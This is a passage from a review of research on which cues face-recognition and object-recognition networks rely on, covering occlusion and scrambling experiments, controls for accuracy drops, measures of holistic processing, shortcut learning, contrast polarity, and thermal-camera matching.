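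In the later conference abstract *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) separated information about position from information about content in each patch's list. High-scoring networks preserved the layout of positions into deeper layers, while distant patches modified the content. This resembles Saha and colleagues' finding that changing the nose altered the representation of the eyes in face-trained transformers.

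### Which parts of a face matter

Researchers have asked which local features a network needs to recognize faces. The "critical" features that Abudarham and colleagues identified include details of the eyes, eyebrows and lips but not the shape of the nose. Because the researchers replaced four or five features at a time, their results do not rank individual features.

*Understanding of facial features in face perception* (2024) provides a ranking. The researchers trained a ResNet-101 three times, each time on a different set of 512 people, then covered one part of each test face with a rectangle of zeros. The pictures were 112 by 112 pixels, and the rectangle covered 800 pixels for the eyes, mouth or nose and 400 for the eyebrows. Accuracy on unaltered faces averaged 86.5%.

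| Part covered | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eyebrows | 43.0 points |
| Eyes | 30.1 points |
| Mouth | 20.3 points |
| Nose | 14.5 points |
| Random areas of matching size | 6.0 points |

Eyebrows ranked first in all three sets, even though their rectangle was half the size. This ranking broadly agrees with Abudarham and colleagues' division, and with the experiment in which swapping the eyes changed a person's identity more often than swapping the nose or mouth.

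The ranking of eyebrows is uncertain. When the researchers blurred each part instead of covering it, even heavy blurring of the eyebrows did less harm than blurring any other part. The network evidently does not rely on the fine detail of eyebrows. It may rely on a dark band in roughly the right place, which blurring preserves, or a solid rectangle just above the eyes may itself be misleading. Rectangles in random places do not control for the second possibility. Filling the area with the surrounding skin tone, as an earlier study of people did, would help separate the two explanations.

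Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that scores regions by how much they appear to contribute to an answer, also gave the eyebrows the lowest weight of the four parts. The researchers speculate that the network fails to shift weight to other parts when the eyebrows are missing.

They also covered two parts at once, and compared the loss with the sum of the two separate losses.

| Parts covered | Loss together | Sum of separate losses |
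|---|---|---|
| Eyebrows and mouth | 68.9 | 63.3 |
| Eyes and mouth | 63.0 | 50.4 |
| Eyebrows and nose | 60.5 | 57.5 |
| Eyebrows and eyes | 54.5 | 73.1 |
| Eyes and nose | 45.2 | 44.6 |
| Mouth and nose | 34.3 | 34.8 |

The researchers interpret it as evidence of holistic processing when covering two parts of a face together reduces accuracy by more than the sum of the losses from covering each part alone. However, a network that only adds up local evidence can produce the same pattern. Suppose a woman's correct name leads the next name by 3 points, and her eyes and her mouth each contribute 2 points of that lead. Covering either part leaves a lead of 1 point, so the network still answers correctly. Covering both puts the correct name 1 point behind, so the network makes an error, even though neither part affects how it represents the other. Brendel and Bethge's test avoids this problem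 because it compares the evidence instead of the number of correct answers.

### From objects to faces

The object experiments show that networks can reach high accuracy without using arrangement, and that they differ greatly in how much they use it. Both findings probably hold for face-trained networks, but the particular scores do not apply to them. An anagram works because a wolf and an elephant have different layouts, whereas all faces share one. A network that scores high on anagrams can use the differences in arrangement that distinguish one animal from another, but these could be much coarser than the differences in spacing that distinguish two faces.

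Faces are also a special case because images of them are aligned. A network trained on these images can associate a local detail with one place in the picture, so it might fail on a scrambled face even if it uses only local evidence. Object photographs vary more in position, so a network has less opportunity to learn such associations.

Farahat and colleagues' results suggest that a network makes more use of arrangement when local detail is scarce. Sharp photographs of faces have plenty of local detail in the eyebrows, eyes and lips, whereas the computer-generated faces on which Jang and colleagues' face-trained networks favoured arrangement differed in only a few ways. For ordinary photographs, the closest equivalent of a BagNet is the patch-averaging network that Ozturk and colleagues tested, which matched a whole-face network at verification. But each of its patches is a quarter of the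 picture wide and covers about 6% of the picture, roughly three times the share of the largest BagNet squares. A patch that size can contain an eye, its eyebrow and the gap between them, so even this network has access to some of the distances that make up the second-order configuration.

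## What a fall in accuracy shows about reliance

Most experiments with scrambled, inverted and negative faces lead to the same argument:

1. The alteration removes a cue, C.
2. The network's accuracy falls.
3. Nothing else explains the fall.
4. The network therefore relied on C.

If all three premises are true, the conclusion follows. Measuring a fall in accuracy is fairly easy, but removing only one cue and ruling out other explanations for the fall are much harder.

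### What the alteration removes

Burgert and colleagues checked their alterations on 800 ImageNet photographs. They scored texture by the amount of fine detail, and shape by how well the edges matched those of the original. On both scales, 1 means no change. The filter they used to suppress texture lowered the texture score to 0.52 and the shape score to 0.80, so by these measures it removed only about half the texture and also damaged the shape. Shuffling blocks in a six-by-six grid left the texture score at 1.00 and lowered the shape score to 0.18. But the shape score compares edges at the same place in the two pictures, so moving an undamaged ear lowers it much as destroying the ear would. The 0.18 therefore doesn't show how much local shape survived.

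Altering a face can also disrupt more than one kind of information at once. Scrambling usually removes both first-order and second-order configuration. Lee, Janssen and Estudillo (2022), in *A featural account for own-face processing?*, mention the suggestion that inversion disrupts the processing of single features as well as holistic processing. If so, poor recognition of inverted faces doesn't show which of the two kinds of processing a person needed.

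Negation reverses contrast polarity rather than removing it. A network that uses polarity may therefore receive evidence for the wrong person, which can lower accuracy more than a lack of evidence would. A line drawing comes closer to removing polarity, because it marks edges without showing which side is lighter, but it also loses the tones of skin and hair.

### How large the fall is

Because guessing scores much higher in some tasks than in others, the same fall can mean different things. To compare datasets with different numbers of categories, Burgert and colleagues rescaled their results in this way:

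share kept = (accuracy on altered images − chance) / (accuracy on originals − chance)

If accuracy drops from 95% to 55%, a classifier keeps 11% of its above-chance accuracy in a verification test, where guessing scores 50%, but 58% in a test of identifying faces from a gallery of 1,000 people, where guessing scores 0.1%.

The measured fall in accuracy also depends on the rule for counting an answer as correct. When Burgert and colleagues compared networks with people, they counted a network as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5. A network could rank the right category first and still be marked wrong because the probability it gave that category had dropped too low. They found nearly the same pattern when they counted the top-ranked category instead, so the rule doesn't seem to have affected their conclusions.

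### Pictures unlike any in training

The most common objection to the third premise is that the network may fail on altered pictures because they are unlike anything it has trained on, not because C is missing. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs scored 76.7% on the originals and 0.5% on the altered pictures. New copies trained from scratch on pictures altered in the same way averaged 63.5%. The remaining pixels evidently held enough information to identify most of the objects, but the original network could not use it.

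The new networks may use different information from the original, so their results do not establish that missing information explains only 13 points of the original network's fall and strangeness the other 63. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) points out that a retrained network fits whatever information is left, including features that the original did not learn or did not need. Retraining can therefore show that the altered pictures still contain enough information for the task, but not what the original network relied on.

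A small test by Hooker and colleagues also illustrates the difference. They generated data with 16 numbers per example, only four of which carried information about the answer. When they removed the 12 uninformative numbers first, the accuracy of an already trained model fell quickly, while models retrained at each stage lost no accuracy until the informative numbers began to be removed. The trained model probably did rely on the uninformative numbers, although the task could be done without them. All 16 numbers contained noise from the same source, so the model could use the uninformative ones to estimate the noise and subtract it. The researchers, however, treat the trained model's fall in accuracy as a false alarm.

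*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) argues that replacing information can harm a network through "deletion", which removes useful information, and "spoofing", which adds misleading information. Spoofing can make the network treat one input as another or produce internal activity that never occurred in training. Li and Janson studied both effects in GPT-2-small, a small language model, as it chose a name to complete a sentence. Researchers often disable a component of a model by replacing its output with zero or with its average value. Li and Janson instead searched for the fixed value that did the least harm. Any fixed value deletes all the information that the component carried about the sentence, so any extra harm from using zero or the average must come from spoofing. For the median component, the best value did only 11% as much harm as zero and 33% as much as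 the average.

These percentages come from a language model and do not apply to pictures, but the reasoning does. If several alterations all completely remove the arrangement of a face, the one that lowers accuracy least gives the best upper limit on how much losing the arrangement alone lowers accuracy.

Strange pictures do not always cause a large fall in accuracy. The basic ResNet-50 that Burgert and colleagues tested kept most of its accuracy on pictures of coarsely shuffled objects, which look very odd. A better test of reliance on C is whether the network does worse on pictures without C than on equally strange pictures that keep C.

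### A control that keeps the cue

Suppose a researcher tests two networks, A and B, that identify faces from a gallery of 100 people. C is the arrangement of the parts. To remove it, the researcher cuts each face into tiles and shuffles them. For the control, the researcher leaves the tiles in place but makes some lighter and others darker, which adds borders like those in a scrambled face. The researcher adjusts the brightness until a network that only adds up small patches, and so can't use arrangement, does equally badly on the scrambled faces and the controls. The invented results are:

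| Pictures | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 95% |
| Scrambled | 40% | 40% |
| Negative | 85% | 45% |
| Control, with tiles in place | 90% | 45% |

Scrambling lowers each network's accuracy by 55 points, but the control suggests that the two falls have different causes. Network A loses only 5 points on the control, so most of its fall on scrambled faces probably comes from the loss of arrangement. Network B loses 50 points on the control, even though every part is in its usual place. Scrambling lowers its accuracy by only 5 points more, which is little reason to think that it relies on arrangement. If each condition used 200 different faces, the standard error of that 5-point difference would be about 5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

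Network B also does badly on negatives, but it does just as badly on the control, so it may fail on strange pictures of any kind rather than rely on contrast polarity. Negation needs its own control, because lightening some tiles can change which of two neighbouring regions is lighter. One option is to distort the tones strongly while keeping their order, for example by squeezing all the bright tones together.

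Comparing the two falls gives only a rough estimate of reliance on arrangement. Network B might use arrangement in normal faces but lose so much accuracy because of the borders that scrambling has little further effect. If its score on the control had been 1%, the level of guessing, scrambling could not have lowered it. The researcher would then need milder versions of both alterations. Matching the pictures with a patch-based network also doesn't guarantee that they are equally strange to A and B.

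Burgert and colleagues used a related alteration, which rotates each block in place. This adds borders but also turns the contents of each block, so it would be a fair control only for a network that can recognise rotated parts.

### When accuracy does not fall

If removing C leaves accuracy unchanged, the network did not need C for those pictures. It may still use C when C is available, because several cues often point to the same answer. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant features has been removed.

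Burgert and colleagues mostly used the ImageNet photographs that a trained ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence. These photographs probably contain more evidence than a network needs, so it can lose some and still classify them correctly. Removing the same cue from harder photographs might cause more errors.

One way to look for redundancy is to remove two cues at once. When Burgert and colleagues did this with object photographs, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

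It also helps to separate three questions that researchers can easily confuse:

| Question | How to test it | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can the network learn C? | Train it on pictures in which only C gives the answer | Whether ordinary training teaches it to use C |
| Does it respond to C? | Change C and measure the change in the embedding | Whether its answers change |
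| Does it need C? | Remove C, keep everything else and count the correct answers | Whether it would need C for other pictures |

Jang and colleagues' letter patterns tested the first question, and Strehle and colleagues' displaced eyes and mouths tested the second.

### Same answers from different information

In photographs, the shape of a face and the colouring of its surface vary together, so it is hard to tell which one a network needs. Generated faces avoid this problem. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, made about 26 million pictures of 2,000 invented people with a program that controls three-dimensional shape separately from texture, meaning the colours of the skin and features. A ten-layer CNN trained on 60% of the pictures identified the people in the rest with over 99.9% accuracy.

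The researchers then added random changes to two of the faces. Changing the shape left accuracy at 100%, while changing the texture lowered it by about 55%. They also made shape changes five times as large as the variation that distinguished the invented people from one another. Some of these faces were grotesque, but the network still identified the faces as the original people 97% and 94% of the time. Earlier studies suggest that humans, by contrast, see a different person when the shape changes but not when the texture does.

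The network evidently did not rely on the correct shape to answer correctly when the texture was intact, but shape still affected the strength of its response. For one face, the shape of the jaw, mouth and forehead mattered most. Each invented person had a distinctive texture as well as a distinctive shape, so the network could succeed by learning either. The test covers only two faces, and a network trained on people with similar colouring might have to rely on shape.

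Xu, Garrod and colleagues found in *Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification* that a network of the same design, like people, did worse when it had to recognise a person from an angle at which it had seen only other people. To find out whether it used the same information as people, they divided the pictures into five bands, from fine detail to coarse patterns. People mainly use a middle band to identify faces, but the network used all five and relied more on the coarser ones. Its accuracy was 97% without the finest band and 16% without the two finest. Some of the drop may again have occurred because the altered pictures were unfamiliar to the network, which had trained only on complete ones.

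*Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* (Daube, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tests more directly whether a network that matches people's answers uses the same features they do. Fourteen volunteers looked at sets of six generated faces. From each set, they chose the face most like a colleague they pictured from memory, and rated the similarity on a six-point scale. Each volunteer did this 1,800 times for each of four colleagues.

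The researchers trained five networks on about three million generated pictures. The networks had the same basic design but were trained for different tasks, such as naming the person or reconstructing the picture. For each network, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicted a volunteer's ratings from its embeddings. They made similar predictions from the generator's shape settings, its texture settings and a simple summary of the pixels.

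The network that best predicted the volunteers' ratings had learned to reconstruct a front view of a face from a picture taken at any angle. Networks that had learned only to tell people apart did less well. The best network's predictions largely overlapped with those from the shape settings, which suggests that the volunteers and the network's embedding used similar shape information. Texture could not predict the ratings.

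However, the pixel summary did almost as well as the best networks, so on these results alone, a simple comparison of pixels could plausibly explain how people judged the faces. The researchers then showed 12 other people versions of the four colleagues that were turned to either side, aged to 80 or changed to the opposite sex. On the turned faces, the pixel summary matched people's answers much less well than the best network did. It remained competitive only on the aged faces, where it did slightly better.

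The fitted formulas can use any information in an embedding that helps predict a person's ratings, even if the network makes little use of it in its own task. Daube and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings directly from the networks, without fitting a formula, but failed. The study is therefore good evidence about which embeddings contain the shape information that people use, but weaker evidence about which information the networks rely on.

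### Controls and what they rule out

Several other controls can strengthen an argument based on a fall in accuracy or a change in the embedding. Each addresses a different alternative explanation.

| Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Pixel baseline | The result only reflects how much the pixels changed |
| Untrained network of the same design | The design produces the result without any learning |
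| Object-trained network | Training on any large set of photographs produces the result |
| Local-only model | Small regions, including the borders between tiles, are enough for the task |
| Paired images with identical patches | One picture contains more local evidence than the other |
| Training on altered images | The altered pictures no longer contain enough information |
| Human observers | The altered pictures are too damaged for anyone to recognise |

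Strehle and colleagues used a pixel baseline to check whether moving the parts had simply changed the photographs more than swapping them had. Daube and colleagues found that such a baseline can seem better than it is if the test pictures are too alike, for example if every face looks straight ahead.

An object-trained network is especially useful when researchers claim that face training makes a network more like people. In *Human face perception reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), Guo, Schütt and colleagues found that, over all the types of picture they tested, a network trained on ImageNet objects matched people's similarity judgements about as well as one trained to identify faces in photographs. Without the object-trained network, the face-trained network's good match might have looked like a result of face training. On randomly chosen, realistic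 generated faces, however, the face-trained network matched people better than any other network in the study.

Doshi and colleagues' visual anagram test used both a local-only model and paired images. Neither picture in a pair is a damaged version of the other, so strangeness can't easily explain why a network would recognise both. A high score is therefore strong evidence that a network can use arrangement.

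Success is more informative than failure when researchers train networks on altered images or test people with them. Hosseini and colleagues trained networks on negative digits and traffic signs, and the networks learned to recognise them, so the negatives still contained enough information for recognition. If a network or a person fails, the information may be gone, or it may be in a form they can't use.

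Comparisons with people also depend on how similar the two tests are. Burgert and colleagues showed people each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit the time for deeper processing. The 20 participants chose from 16 categories but could also answer "not clear". The networks had no such option, but their answers needed a probability above 0.5, which had a similar effect.

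### Poor agreement between tests of holistic processing

The argument also assumes that C is a single, well-defined cue, which is doubtful for holistic processing. Psychologists measure holistic processing mainly through the inversion effect, the composite effect and the part-whole effect, which is the advantage of seeing a part within a whole face. If all three measured the same ability, people with a large effect on one test should tend to have large effects on the others.

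In *The Inversion, Part-Whole, and Composite Effects Reflect Distinct Perceptual Mechanisms*, Rezlescu, Susilo and colleagues (2017) gave 282 people all three tests. The correlations between the effects ranged from −0.03 to 0.28, so the most closely related pair shared only about 8% of their variation. People's ability to perceive faces correlated 0.42 with the inversion effect, 0.25 with the part-whole effect and 0.04 with the composite effect. The researchers conclude that the effects reflect distinct mechanisms and argue against using the term "holistic processing" for all three.

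Even different versions of the same test can give inconsistent results. *What is holistic processing, and is it related to face perception?* (Rezlescu, Susilo and Caramazza, 2015) measured the inversion effect in 80 people using four tasks. Correlations between the tasks ranged from −0.16 to 0.19, and the two most similar tasks correlated at only 0.01.

Some of the poor agreement may come from measurement error. Each effect is a difference between two scores, and such differences are often unreliable. In general:

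observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

In *Different measures of holistic face processing*, Boutet, Nelson and colleagues (2021) tested 223 people. With their preferred scoring method, correlations between the measures ranged from −0.05 to 0.18. The highest was between the part-whole effect and a test of how much inversion impairs the detection of spacing changes. These two measures had reliabilities of 0.41 and 0.48, so even a perfect relationship would have produced an observed correlation of only about 0.44. Correcting for this raises 0.18 to about 0.41, which is still modest. They conclude that the tests measure distinct but partly overlapping processes. Their result for inversion is less certain because many people scored close to the maximum in that test.

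Evidence from brain injury supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Leong, Ismail and Estudillo studied a patient who had difficulty recognising faces after a stroke (*Persistent task-specific impairment of holistic face processing in acquired prosopagnosia*). The patient had an unusually small inversion effect but normal part-whole and composite effects, and the pattern was the same four years later. However, the patient correctly recognised only 25% of upright faces in the first inversion test, so inversion could not lower the score much.

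The inversion, composite and part-whole effects could share a cause even though they correlate only weakly across people. If nearly everyone had the shared mechanism to about the same degree, differences between people would come mostly from other abilities and from chance. Networks can vary much more, because researchers can change their design and training, so measuring all three effects in a large and varied set of networks would be a stronger test of whether they occur together. Until that is done, an inversion effect in a network is not good evidence that the network would also show a composite or part-whole effect.

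## When relying on a cue is a shortcut

A test can show that a network relies on a cue, but whether that reliance is a fault depends on what the network is for. A network that recognises people partly by their eyebrows, for example, is using real information about them.

### Shortcuts and other reasons for failure

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real-world ones. For example, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same pattern, but did no better than guessing when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to rely on their location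 instead of their shape.

Their classification of rules depends on where each one works:

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Pictures from different conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | Works | Fails | Usually fails |
| Shortcut | Works | Works | Fails |
| Intended | Works | Works | Works |

An ordinary test would expose a network that had overfitted by memorising a speck of dust on each training photograph. A network that relies on a shortcut still passes, because the test pictures contain the same misleading pattern as the training pictures.

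A network can also fail in new conditions because it has never learned what a valid cue looks like there. Suppose it recognises a man by the shape of his eyelids but has seen only upright faces. It may fail when his photograph is upside down, although his eyelids still identify him. This is an ordinary limit of training, since more varied examples could teach the network to recognise his eyelids at any angle. Relying on location to identify a star is a shortcut, because no training could make location a reliable sign once stars can appear anywhere. Both failures produce the same fall in accuracy.

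The definition also requires someone to decide what the intended rule is, which Geirhos and colleagues say is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". The aim is not always to copy people; in medicine, for instance, it may be to do better than them. A more practical test is whether the cue fails in conditions the system must handle. By this test, the same network can be using a shortcut in one job and a valid cue in another.

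### Why networks prefer some cues

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They made pictures containing a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape was an imperfect cue to the picture's category. A ResNet-18, a small CNN, relied too heavily on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less reliable cue.

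"Too heavily" needs a standard, because the best strategy often uses both clues. The researchers therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier:

shortcut bias = network's reliance − best classifier's reliance

In related experiments with generated numbers instead of pictures, this bias was small in networks that only add and multiply by fixed weights. It was larger in networks that also set negative values to zero, as most image classifiers do, and it grew with the number of layers.

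The amount of training data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that a network behaves as if it were choosing the rule with the lowest total cost:

cost = L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per example to correct the rule's predictions. In practice, a rule is treated as simple if a network can learn it from few examples. Suppose a colour rule has an L of 100 and a D of 0.5, and a shape rule has an L of 1,000 and a D of 0.2. The colour rule needs fewer bits in total (L + ND) until there are 3,000 examples, after which the shape rule needs fewer.

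The researchers tested this on coloured handwritten digits. With few examples, networks relied on the colour, and with more they switched to the digit's shape. In another version, the most predictive cue was a pattern hidden in the last column of pixels. The pattern had many variants, so networks needed many examples to learn it. They relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the hidden pattern with more. Across all versions, the predicted and actual switching points correlated at 0.976. More data can therefore remove one shortcut and introduce another. However, the theory assumes that each rule uses a separate cue, whereas the cues in a photograph of a face overlap.

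*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each picture joined a digit to a photograph, either a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to classify the picture, but the networks' answers depended entirely on the digit. Making the networks larger or combining several of them did not change this.

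Researchers disagree on what makes a cue available. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that availability is much harder to define mathematically than predictivity. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) emphasises cues that account for much of the variation between pictures, such as colour or background. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks classifying textures learn from a few coarse patterns, although the fine detail is more predictive. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) shows mathematically that shortcuts can dominate even when researchers control for training's tendency to put the boundary between categories as far as possible from the nearest examples. Some earlier theories attributed shortcuts to this tendency.

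None of these experiments used faces. If the same principles apply, a network should easily learn large contrasts, such as the one between hair and forehead, because they cover many pixels and a single filter can detect them. The distance between the eyes and mouth should be harder to learn. But Jang and colleagues' networks relied more on the arrangement of letters than on the letters themselves, so which cues are easier to learn may depend on the training pictures.

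### Local features

Local features can be shortcuts or valid cues. The BagNet that identified a tench partly from the fingers holding it was using a shortcut, because those fingers are absent when the fish is in a river. Eyebrows and eyelids are valid cues for a network identifying a woman, because they are part of her face in any setting.

A recogniser that uses only such features may fail to distinguish a scrambled face from an intact one. This would matter for a system that has to decide whether a picture shows a real face. It matters much less for a system that compares travellers with their passport photos, because travellers' faces all have the same basic arrangement. Ignoring the arrangement makes that system different from people, but it isn't a shortcut.

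The same recogniser could still fail in ordinary use if it relied on one small region, because a fringe can cover the eyebrows and a distant camera can blur the eyelids. To test whether this reliance is a shortcut, a researcher should hide or blur the regions that are often hidden or blurred in ordinary use. Scrambling leaves those regions visible, so a good score on scrambled faces would not rule out this weakness.

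### The dispute over contrast polarity

Hosseini and colleagues regard failure on negatives as evidence that a network has not learned the concepts it appears to know. They argue that a negative keeps the structure and meaning of a picture and people can usually still recognise it, so a network that had learned what a stop sign is should recognise one in negative too. They suggest that current training leads networks to memorise their inputs rather than learn concepts.

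This argument is stronger for signs than for faces. People lose almost no accuracy on negative signs but a great deal on negative faces, and nobody takes this as evidence that they haven't learned what their favourite actors look like. Hosseini and colleagues themselves warn that turning a picture into a negative might change its correct label when a dataset has many closely related categories, and individual faces are very closely related categories.

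Polarity is arguably a valid cue because it rarely changes in real faces. According to Gilad and colleagues, the eyes remain darker than the forehead and cheeks in all but the most unnatural lighting, and dark or oily skin does not usually alter this. They note that when Viola and Jones searched thousands of comparisons between image regions for ones that indicate a face, the best two both involved contrast around the eyes. Pawan Sinha, one of Gilad's co-authors, also built a face detector from contrast. According to *The importance of contrast features in rat vision*, it detects a face when 12 pairs of regions have the expected order of light and dark, and changes in lighting have little effect on it. Experiments that restored the eye region of negatives show that people also depend on this order.

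This defence has two limits. Polarity around the eyes is stable because nearly everyone has it, which makes it good for detecting faces but not for telling them apart. A network that identifies people may rely on less stable contrasts, such as hair being darker than skin, which bleach can reverse. The measurements also leave out some common conditions, because Liu-Shuang and colleagues compared eye and cheek brightness in 700 photographs of faces with no hair, glasses or heavy make-up in those regions.

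The usual order fails in real life when light comes from below, and people have trouble with this lighting too. *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences* reports how long faces took to enter awareness while a distracting display suppressed them. Turning a face upside down changed this time less when the light came from below than from above.

Whether relying on a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on what the classifier is used for. A classifier of handwritten digits has to handle dark ink on white paper, so if it works only on white strokes against black, it has learned a shortcut. A face recogniser that is never given faces lit from below can safely rely on the eyes being darker than the skin. The risk of deliberate attack also matters. Hosseini and colleagues point out that someone with no access to a network can fool it by altering a picture in a way that leaves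 it recognisable to people. If a website blocks pictures of a particular person, a user could upload a negative, and anyone who downloaded it could restore the original by reversing it. That website has to handle negatives, but a passport gate doesn't, because it takes its own photographs.

### Ignoring what people find decisive

A network can also differ from people by ignoring a cue that people consider decisive. Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, tested six commercial face recognition systems in 2019. People judging whether two pictures showed the same person were right about 70% of the time on four difficult sets of ordinary photographs. Most of the systems did far better, and the best made only six errors in 700 trials.

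The researchers then took two photographs of each of 302 people and altered one of them to change the person's apparent sex or race. To make a man look female, for example, a program added 120% of the difference between an average male face and an average female face to his photograph. The altered face differed from the average woman in much the same way as the original had differed from the average man. The table shows how often each system still matched the two photographs, and its AUC on the ordinary pairs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

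| System | AUC, ordinary pairs | Male to female | Female to male | White to Black, men | White to Black, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9997 | 100% | 99.2% | 76.4% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 0.982 | 93.5% | 88.6% | 19.4% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 0.997 | 100% | 98.5% | 55.8% | 44.7% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 98.8% | 91.7% | 31.1% | 11.3% |
| 5 | 0.982 | 42.9% | 30.3% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.986 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 31.8% | 18.3% |

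System 1 was the best at ordinary matching and also accepted the most altered pairs overall. It rejected nearly all of the ordinary pairs that showed different people, so a lenient threshold alone does not explain its high acceptance rate. System 5's low figures may come partly from a strict threshold, since it also missed many genuine matches in the ordinary tests. The paper gives no acceptance rates for the same photographs before alteration, so it is hard to tell how much the alteration affected each figure.

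The results for race are also less clear for women than for men. Hancock and colleagues used Kairos, one of the six systems, to check the alterations. After the change from White to Black, Kairos labelled 105 of the 132 women as male, so the alteration had apparently changed more than race.

The researchers describe these matches as surprising from a human perspective but "not necessarily wrong". The altered picture did come from a photograph of the same person. No camera produces such a picture, and the right answer is unclear, so the test lacks the well-defined intended solution that Geirhos and colleagues require. The test shows that the systems weigh apparent sex and race much less than people do, but it doesn't show that they have learned a shortcut.

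Ignoring these cues would be a shortcut if it made the systems confuse different people. The experiment does not test this, because every altered pair started from two photographs of one person, and the different people in the ordinary tests resembled each other in features such as age and hair colour. Comparing brothers with sisters would be a better test. If the systems often accepted such pairs as the same person, they would be ignoring a useful difference between real people.

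### Passports, infrared cameras and covered faces

The operator of a passport gate can light travellers from the front and ask them to remove their hats and sunglasses, but can't stop them from ageing, dyeing their hair or wearing make-up. Relying on the tone of the skin around the eyes is therefore fairly safe there, while relying on hair is a shortcut. This concern is realistic because hair was among the critical features in Abudarham and colleagues' experiment.

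The gate must also reject impostors. *Seeing through disguise* (Noyes, Parde and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes evasion, in which people try not to look like themselves, from impersonation, in which they try to look like someone else. A system that tolerates large changes in appearance handles evasion better but may accept more impersonators. Scrambled and negative faces don't test this trade-off.

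A system that matches thermal pictures of faces to ordinary ones cannot count on the usual order of light and dark, so relying on it would be a shortcut. A thermal camera records heat given off by the skin, so a warm region can look bright even if it is dark in a photograph. Near-infrared cameras also work in the dark, but they record reflected light, and their pictures resemble grey photographs.

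In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2026) compared two networks with similar designs on these tasks. One had been trained only on ordinary colour photographs, and the other had been adapted to match pictures from different types of camera. The adapted network did better on thermal pictures, so part of the ordinary network's difficulty came from its training. But thermal pictures were the hardest type for both networks, perhaps because some of the information was missing. Abaare, Ianetta and colleagues (2026) note in *VTF900* that thermal pictures lack the fine shapes and textures that ordinary ones show.

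Abaare and colleagues also show how demanding real use can be. On front-facing pictures of 900 people, a vision transformer reached an AUC of 97.68%. But with the threshold set to accept 1% of pairs showing different people, it accepted only 51.10% of pairs showing the same person. At that setting, a search through all 900 people would return about nine wrong matches. The researchers also had to retrain a standard face detector before it worked properly on thermal pictures. These results don't show which cue the systems rely on, so the poor performance could come from a shortcut, an ordinary limit of training or a lack of information.

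In the experiment that covered one part of the face at a time, covering the eyebrows reduced the network's accuracy most. A low cap can hide the eyebrows. If the network must recognise people in caps, and training on covered faces shows that the eyes, nose and mouth are enough to identify them, its reliance on eyebrows is a shortcut. If no system or person can identify the covered faces, the problem is missing information. Relying on eyebrows may do no harm at a gate where everyone removes their caps.

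### Remedies and their limits

The most common remedy is to train on altered pictures. Geirhos and colleagues recommend this when engineers understand the alteration well and know that it should not affect the answer. For example, a system that has to recognise objects at any angle can train on rotated pictures.

Such training may help only with the alteration it includes. A network trained on both ordinary and negative faces could learn separate responses to each and still fail on faces lit from below. Gilad and colleagues point out that a negative of a face lit from above differs from an ordinary photograph of a face lit from below. So doing well on negatives would not show that the network can handle unusual lighting.

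Removing one source of a cue can also leave others. Geirhos and colleagues describe an Amazon hiring program that favoured men. Removing applicants' names would not have fixed this, because the program could infer an applicant's sex from the names of women's colleges. Similarly, a face network trained on pictures with the hair cropped out might infer hair colour from the eyebrows. Training object classifiers on images with misleading textures increased their shape bias but hardly changed their Configural Shape Score.

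Some remedies create a new weakness. Adding shifted and mirrored digits to the training set made Hosseini and colleagues' network worse on negatives. When Noyes and colleagues averaged a face recognition network's embeddings of several photographs of each person, the network became better at recognising people who had disguised themselves to avoid recognition, but worse at telling similar-looking people apart. They then trained a further classifier to distinguish each person from all the others, using several photographs of each. This helped with both evasion and impersonation, probably because it taught the classifier how one person's appearance varies as well as how people differ.

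Training on negatives has a similar risk, because a network that learns to ignore polarity altogether loses a cue that is usually reliable. One alternative is to adapt the network without erasing what it has already learned. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues tested a network adapted in this way. It had learned to match pictures from other cameras while a copy of the original network guided its training, which preserved its performance on ordinary photographs.

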